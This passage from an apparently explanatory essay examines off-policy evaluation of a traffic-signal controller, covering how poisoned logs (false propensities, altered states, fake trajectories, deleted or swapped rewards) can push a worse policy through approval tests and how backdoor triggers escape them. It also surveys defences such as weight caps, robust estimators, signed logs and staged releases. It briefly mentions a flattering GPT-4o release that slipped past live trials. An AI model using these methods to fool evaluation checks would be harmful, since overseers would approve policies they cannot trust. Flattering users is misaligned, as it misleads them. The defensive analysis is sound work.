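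Suppose the junction's log has 1,000 rows, with a reward of 1 if the queues shrank and 0 otherwise. The old controller held or switched with equal probability, so every propensity is 0.5. The new controller is deterministic, and its choice matches the logged action in about half the rows. Those rows contain 275 successes and the others 325. The old controller's average reward is therefore 0.6, and the new one's estimate is 2 × 275 / 1,000, or 0.55, so the operator should keep the old controller.

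An attacker picks one successful row in which the new controller would have chosen the same action, and changes its propensity from 0.5 to 0.005. This raises the row's contribution from 0.002 to 0.2 and the estimate to 0.748, so the operator installs the worse controller.

This calculation ignores the effect of each decision on later traffic. To evaluate a series of decisions, the operator multiplies their weights. Ten decisions with a weight of 2 each have a combined weight of 1,024, so an attacker can create a large weight without using any implausible propensity.

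### Capping the weights

If the operator caps weights at 10, the altered row contributes only 0.01, and the new controller's estimate rises to 0.558. The attacker then needs seven such rows to push the estimate above 0.6.

Capping also distorts honest estimates. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, show that a cap of $U$ changes the average estimate by

$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\mathbb{1}[w>U]\left(1-\frac{U}{w}\right)\bar r(x,a)\right]$$

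where $w$ is the uncapped weight and $\bar r$ the expected reward. Suppose the new controller always switches in a state where the old one switched 4 per cent of the time. The weight is 25, so a cap of 10 keeps only 40 per cent of the reward. If switching succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the estimate counts it as 32 per cent. Capping therefore penalises the policies that differ most from the old one. In the analysis in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026), the error from this bias grows with the share of records above the cap, which an operator can measure.

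When rewards are never negative, capping always biases the estimate downward, so the operator tends to reject good policies instead of approving bad ones. The controller's usual reward is the negative of the waiting time, which makes the bias upward, because capping would shrink the penalties for rarely tried actions and make those actions look better than they are. The operator should add a constant that makes every reward positive or zero before capping.

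A cap does little for operators whose policy never gives any action a very low probability. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that capping didn't help in a benchmark with a minimum probability. Operators can also use the minimum to check the logs. If the controller never assigns a probability below 0.05, a logged propensity of 0.005 must be false.

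### Attacks on the estimators

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, tested how far an attacker could move an estimate by altering the recorded states. Their attacker has the dataset and the new policy, and knows how the operator calculates the estimate. The method relies on influence functions, which measure how quickly the estimate changes as one row changes:

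$$\hat V(D+\Delta)-\hat V(D)\approx\sum_i I_i\cdot\delta_i$$

Here $D$ is the original data, $\Delta$ is the full set of changes, and $\delta_i$ is the change to row $i$. $I_i$ is the influence of row $i$, including its effect on any model the operator fits to the data. The attacker ranks the rows by influence, selects the highest-ranked ones and shifts each as far as the limit allows in the harmful direction.

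The study compared five estimators. BRM fits action values to the data. PDIS multiplies each reward by the product of the importance weights up to that step. WIS and CPDIS use similar weights but divide by their sum, and WDR combines weights with fitted action values. Because the operator had no logged propensities and estimated them from the data, false states could also distort the weights.

All the data came from simulations of cancer treatment, HIV treatment, a grid world, a pole balanced on a cart (Cartpole) and a car driving up a hill (Mountain Car). The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the percentage error that the attack caused in each estimate.

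| Task | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Grid world | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | 0–0.1 | 4–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 0.1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0 |

Lobo and colleagues summarise their results as errors above 340 per cent for HIV and 100 per cent for Mountain Car after an attacker corrupts 3 to 5 per cent of the states. It is unclear how many rows the attacker altered for the table, because its caption gives the share as 1.0 and the main experiments use 5 per cent. Each change could be up to half the typical distance between two states in the dataset, which is larger than the paper's word "marginal" suggests. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

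The operator set a minimum for the estimated propensities, but the Cartpole errors were still enormous because the product of many moderately large weights is huge.

No estimator was safe on every task, but on each task either BRM or WIS stayed within 1 per cent of its original estimate. An operator could therefore calculate both and investigate if they disagree. This check might not work for long, because each attack targeted a single estimator and an attacker who knew about the comparison could target both.

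Ozisik and Thomas's *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) studies an attacker who adds false trajectories to the data used for the approval test. The test approves a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its return is at least the old policy's return. The most damaging false trajectory has the largest possible weight and the highest possible return.

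Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the old policy earns 0.6, and 1,000 honest trajectories have weights that add up to 1,000. WIS estimates the new policy's return at 0.5. With 95 per cent confidence, the test subtracts a margin of about 0.04 and rejects the policy. One false trajectory with a return of 1 and a weight of 1,024 changes the estimate to

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 0.5+1{,}024\times 1}{1{,}000+1{,}024}\approx 0.75$$

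The lower bound is now about 0.71, so the policy passes. WIS divides by the sum of the weights, which gives little protection when one false weight makes up half of that sum. WIS did well on most of Lobo and colleagues' tasks, but their attacker could only shift existing states by a limited amount.

Ozisik and Thomas propose choosing a cap that withstands a set number of false trajectories. For the unnormalised estimator, with 1,000 genuine trajectories and 95 per cent confidence, a cap of about 5 ensures that ten false ones raise the bound by at most 0.05. The operator has to guess how many false trajectories to expect, and a lower cap means more bias. Deleting suspicious trajectories is risky, because a real trajectory can look false when it records a rare event that the policy needs to handle.

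### Estimators that tolerate bad records

Newer estimators reduce the influence of extreme records in other ways. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the ordinary average of the weighted rewards $z_i$ with

$$\hat V_\lambda=\frac{\ln M}{\lambda},\qquad M=\frac{e^{\lambda z_1}+e^{\lambda z_2}+\dots+e^{\lambda z_n}}{n},\qquad \lambda<0$$

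A very large $z_i$ makes its exponential term almost zero, so increasing $z_i$ further has almost no effect. With $\lambda$ at −0.1, the false propensity of 0.005 raises the junction estimate from 0.511 to 0.520, instead of from 0.55 to 0.748. The estimate starts lower because the estimator is biased downward, and more data doesn't remove this bias. In a test with occasional extreme values and a true mean of 1, the bias was about 0.16 with both 100 and 10,000 samples. The variance at 10,000 samples was 0.03, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary average.

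Maity and Mitra (*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, 2025) study an attacker who can replace a small share of rewards while an operator evaluates the deployed policy. They prove that a standard learning method can then converge to any value the attacker wants. For example, if the true reward is always −10, an attacker who controls 1 per cent of the records can raise the average to −5 by changing the reward in those records to 490. A check on the range of rewards would catch this.

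Their robust version splits past records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. The remaining error is proportional to the share of records that are corrupted, and they prove that no method can eliminate such an error. Because the method evaluates the policy already running, it suits monitoring after release better than choosing between untried candidates.

### Other ways a log can mislead

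An attacker can also move rewards from one decision to another, or add or delete records. The table shows how many changes would make the new controller look better than the old one in the 1,000-row example, if the operator calculates both averages from the altered log.

| Change | Number needed | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a propensity to 0.005, with no cap | 1 | Write access to the log |
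| Lower propensities to 0.1 | 7 | Write access to the log |
| Exchange the rewards of two decisions | 26 pairs | The program that joins rewards to decisions |
| Delay a success until it counts as a failure | 51 | The channel that reports outcomes |
| Delete a success | 51 | The database or the queue that feeds it |
| Change a failure to a success | 51 | Write access, or the channel that reports outcomes |

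The attacker deletes or delays records of successful actions that the new controller would not have chosen, because this lowers the old controller's average reward more than the new one's. Swapping rewards between records is harder to notice, because the total reward and the number of rows stay the same.

The Microsoft system gives each decision a key, waits a set time for a reward with the same key, and records a default reward, such as 0, if none arrives. On MSN, the wait was ten minutes and users' browsers reported the clicks. An outsider could therefore withhold or falsify the report for a decision the system made for them, but would need the key to another user's decision to change that user's report. Normally, only an insider or an intruder could delete stored decisions or edit propensities.

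Agarwal and colleagues measured the effects of some accidental errors by introducing each one into a day of MSN training data, training a policy on it, and comparing the policy's estimated performance on the training data with its performance on clean test data. With correct data, the two differed by at most 5 per cent. Editors sometimes override logged actions, which makes the recorded probabilities wrong. When 10 per cent of actions were overridden, the training estimate was off by a factor of 3. When clicks on two popular articles were recorded earlier than the rest, it was off by a factor of 1.3. An attacker who chose which records to change could probably do more damage with fewer changes.

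Editing stored experience can corrupt both training and testing. An intruder could raise the recorded rewards for switching so that the new policy learns to switch too often, and the same false rewards would then help that policy pass its test. The intruder would need the same access to stored records that the SleeperNets backdoor attack assumes.

These attacks are not specific to agents that keep learning. A hospital that evaluates one treatment policy on old records, and never updates the policy, faces the same threat.

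### Whether a test would catch a poisoned policy

An approval test should stop crude poisoning of the training data if the test data is independent, the propensities are correct and there are enough records of the states that matter. A poisoned policy makes worse decisions and so earns a lower return, and the test rejects policies with low returns. If the test data is clean, the robot policies that lost over 80 per cent of their reward in the study by Zhou and colleagues would be easy to reject.

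Test data taken from a tampered log can contain false records even if they were kept separate from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a common design that uses one part of a dataset to choose a candidate policy and another to test its safety, and can end without approving any policy. The separate test prevents a policy from passing because it fits quirks of its training data. But if 2 per cent of the log's records are false, a random split will leave about 2 per cent false in each part. Certified training, such as the COPA method of Wu and colleagues, limits the effect of false records on the policy but doesn't protect the approval test.

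The logged propensities must be the probabilities the system actually used. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (Saco, 2026) recommends recording them after any safety rules have changed the policy's choice. Otherwise, an outsider might be able to make them wrong without editing the log. For example, if the junction gives priority to emergency vehicles, a false priority request could override the controller while the log kept the controller's original probability.

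Saco also suggests grouping records with similar propensities and checking how often the action occurred in each group. If switching had a recorded probability of 0.1, it should have happened in about a tenth of those records. This check can reveal serious errors but can't prove the log is correct. A few false rows could go unnoticed if the operator merges small groups or leaves them out.

Another check is whether the weights average about 1, as they should in an accurate log. In the junction example, the single propensity of 0.005 raises the average to about 1.2, an increase of roughly six times the variation expected by chance. Seven propensities of 0.1 raise it only to 1.06, an increase within twice that variation. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) describes related checks that can detect some systematic errors in a large advertising log.

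Even with perfect records, the test can't measure how a policy behaves in situations the log doesn't cover. A backdoor's trigger normally never appears in the log, so the backdoor doesn't affect the estimate. Errors in rare situations are almost as hard to detect. If the haulage firm's chosen traffic state appears in one row out of 1,000, getting it wrong might lower the average reward by 0.001, while chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 0.03. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* finds that measures of coverage can show which logs are risky, but not which of the candidates tested on the same log to trust.

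### Protecting the log, the test data and the release

An append-only log accepts new records but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. When the cabinet at the junction makes a decision, it could number and sign the record and include a checksum of the previous one. Later edits would invalidate the signature, and deletions would leave gaps in the numbering. Rewards arrive after the decision, so they would need their own signatures and the number of the decision they belong to.

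These controls would stop most of the attacks in the table that require write access, but they protect a record only after it has been signed. The cabinet would sign a false radio message like any other, and an intruder who controlled the cabinet could sign anything. Signing is therefore most useful against people who can reach the database but not the controller.

The operator can also recalculate old decisions. Microsoft's system records which version of the policy made each decision and can reproduce its random choices. Agarwal and colleagues used this to find dropped data and software faults. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) recommends rerunning the production model on real requests and comparing the results with those it originally returned. Recalculation would expose a false propensity unless the attacker had also changed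 the stored policy. It can't verify rewards, because those depend on what happened in the world.

Separately held test data protects better if the attacker can't influence its source. The city could collect a week of records with its own roadside sensors and store them where neither the training program nor the simulator company can write to them. The controller would have to take some random actions during that week, or the records wouldn't cover alternatives to the actions it normally chooses.

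Such data also goes out of date. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's news earned 73 per cent as many clicks the next day as a policy newly trained that day, and 46 per cent the day after. Traffic changes more slowly, but a controller that had correctly adapted to the extra traffic from a new housing estate could still fail a test that used data from before the estate opened.

A staged release measures the new policy on a small share of real decisions, so the result doesn't depend on old propensities. With the old and new controllers alternating at the junction, each would need about 780 decisions, or a little over two hours, for the trial to distinguish success rates of 0.55 and 0.6 with reasonable confidence. In practice it would take longer, because one decision affects the next and traffic varies through the day. The operator should also fix the trial's length in advance. Saco warns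 that ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable if someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks good.

An attacker with a backdoor can wait until a live trial is over before using the trigger, and false radio messages can distort the waiting times that the trial measures. Live trials can also miss a problem that no attacker caused, as OpenAI's did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

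Rolling back to the previous policy limits the damage from problems the trial misses. Agarwal and colleagues suggest continuing to estimate how the previous policy would have performed and restoring it automatically if the new one falls too far behind. That comparison uses new log records, so an attacker who can falsify them could hide a bad policy's poor performance or trigger the removal of a good policy. The operator could reduce this risk by basing the rollback decision on data from the roadside sensors instead of the radios that supply the controller.
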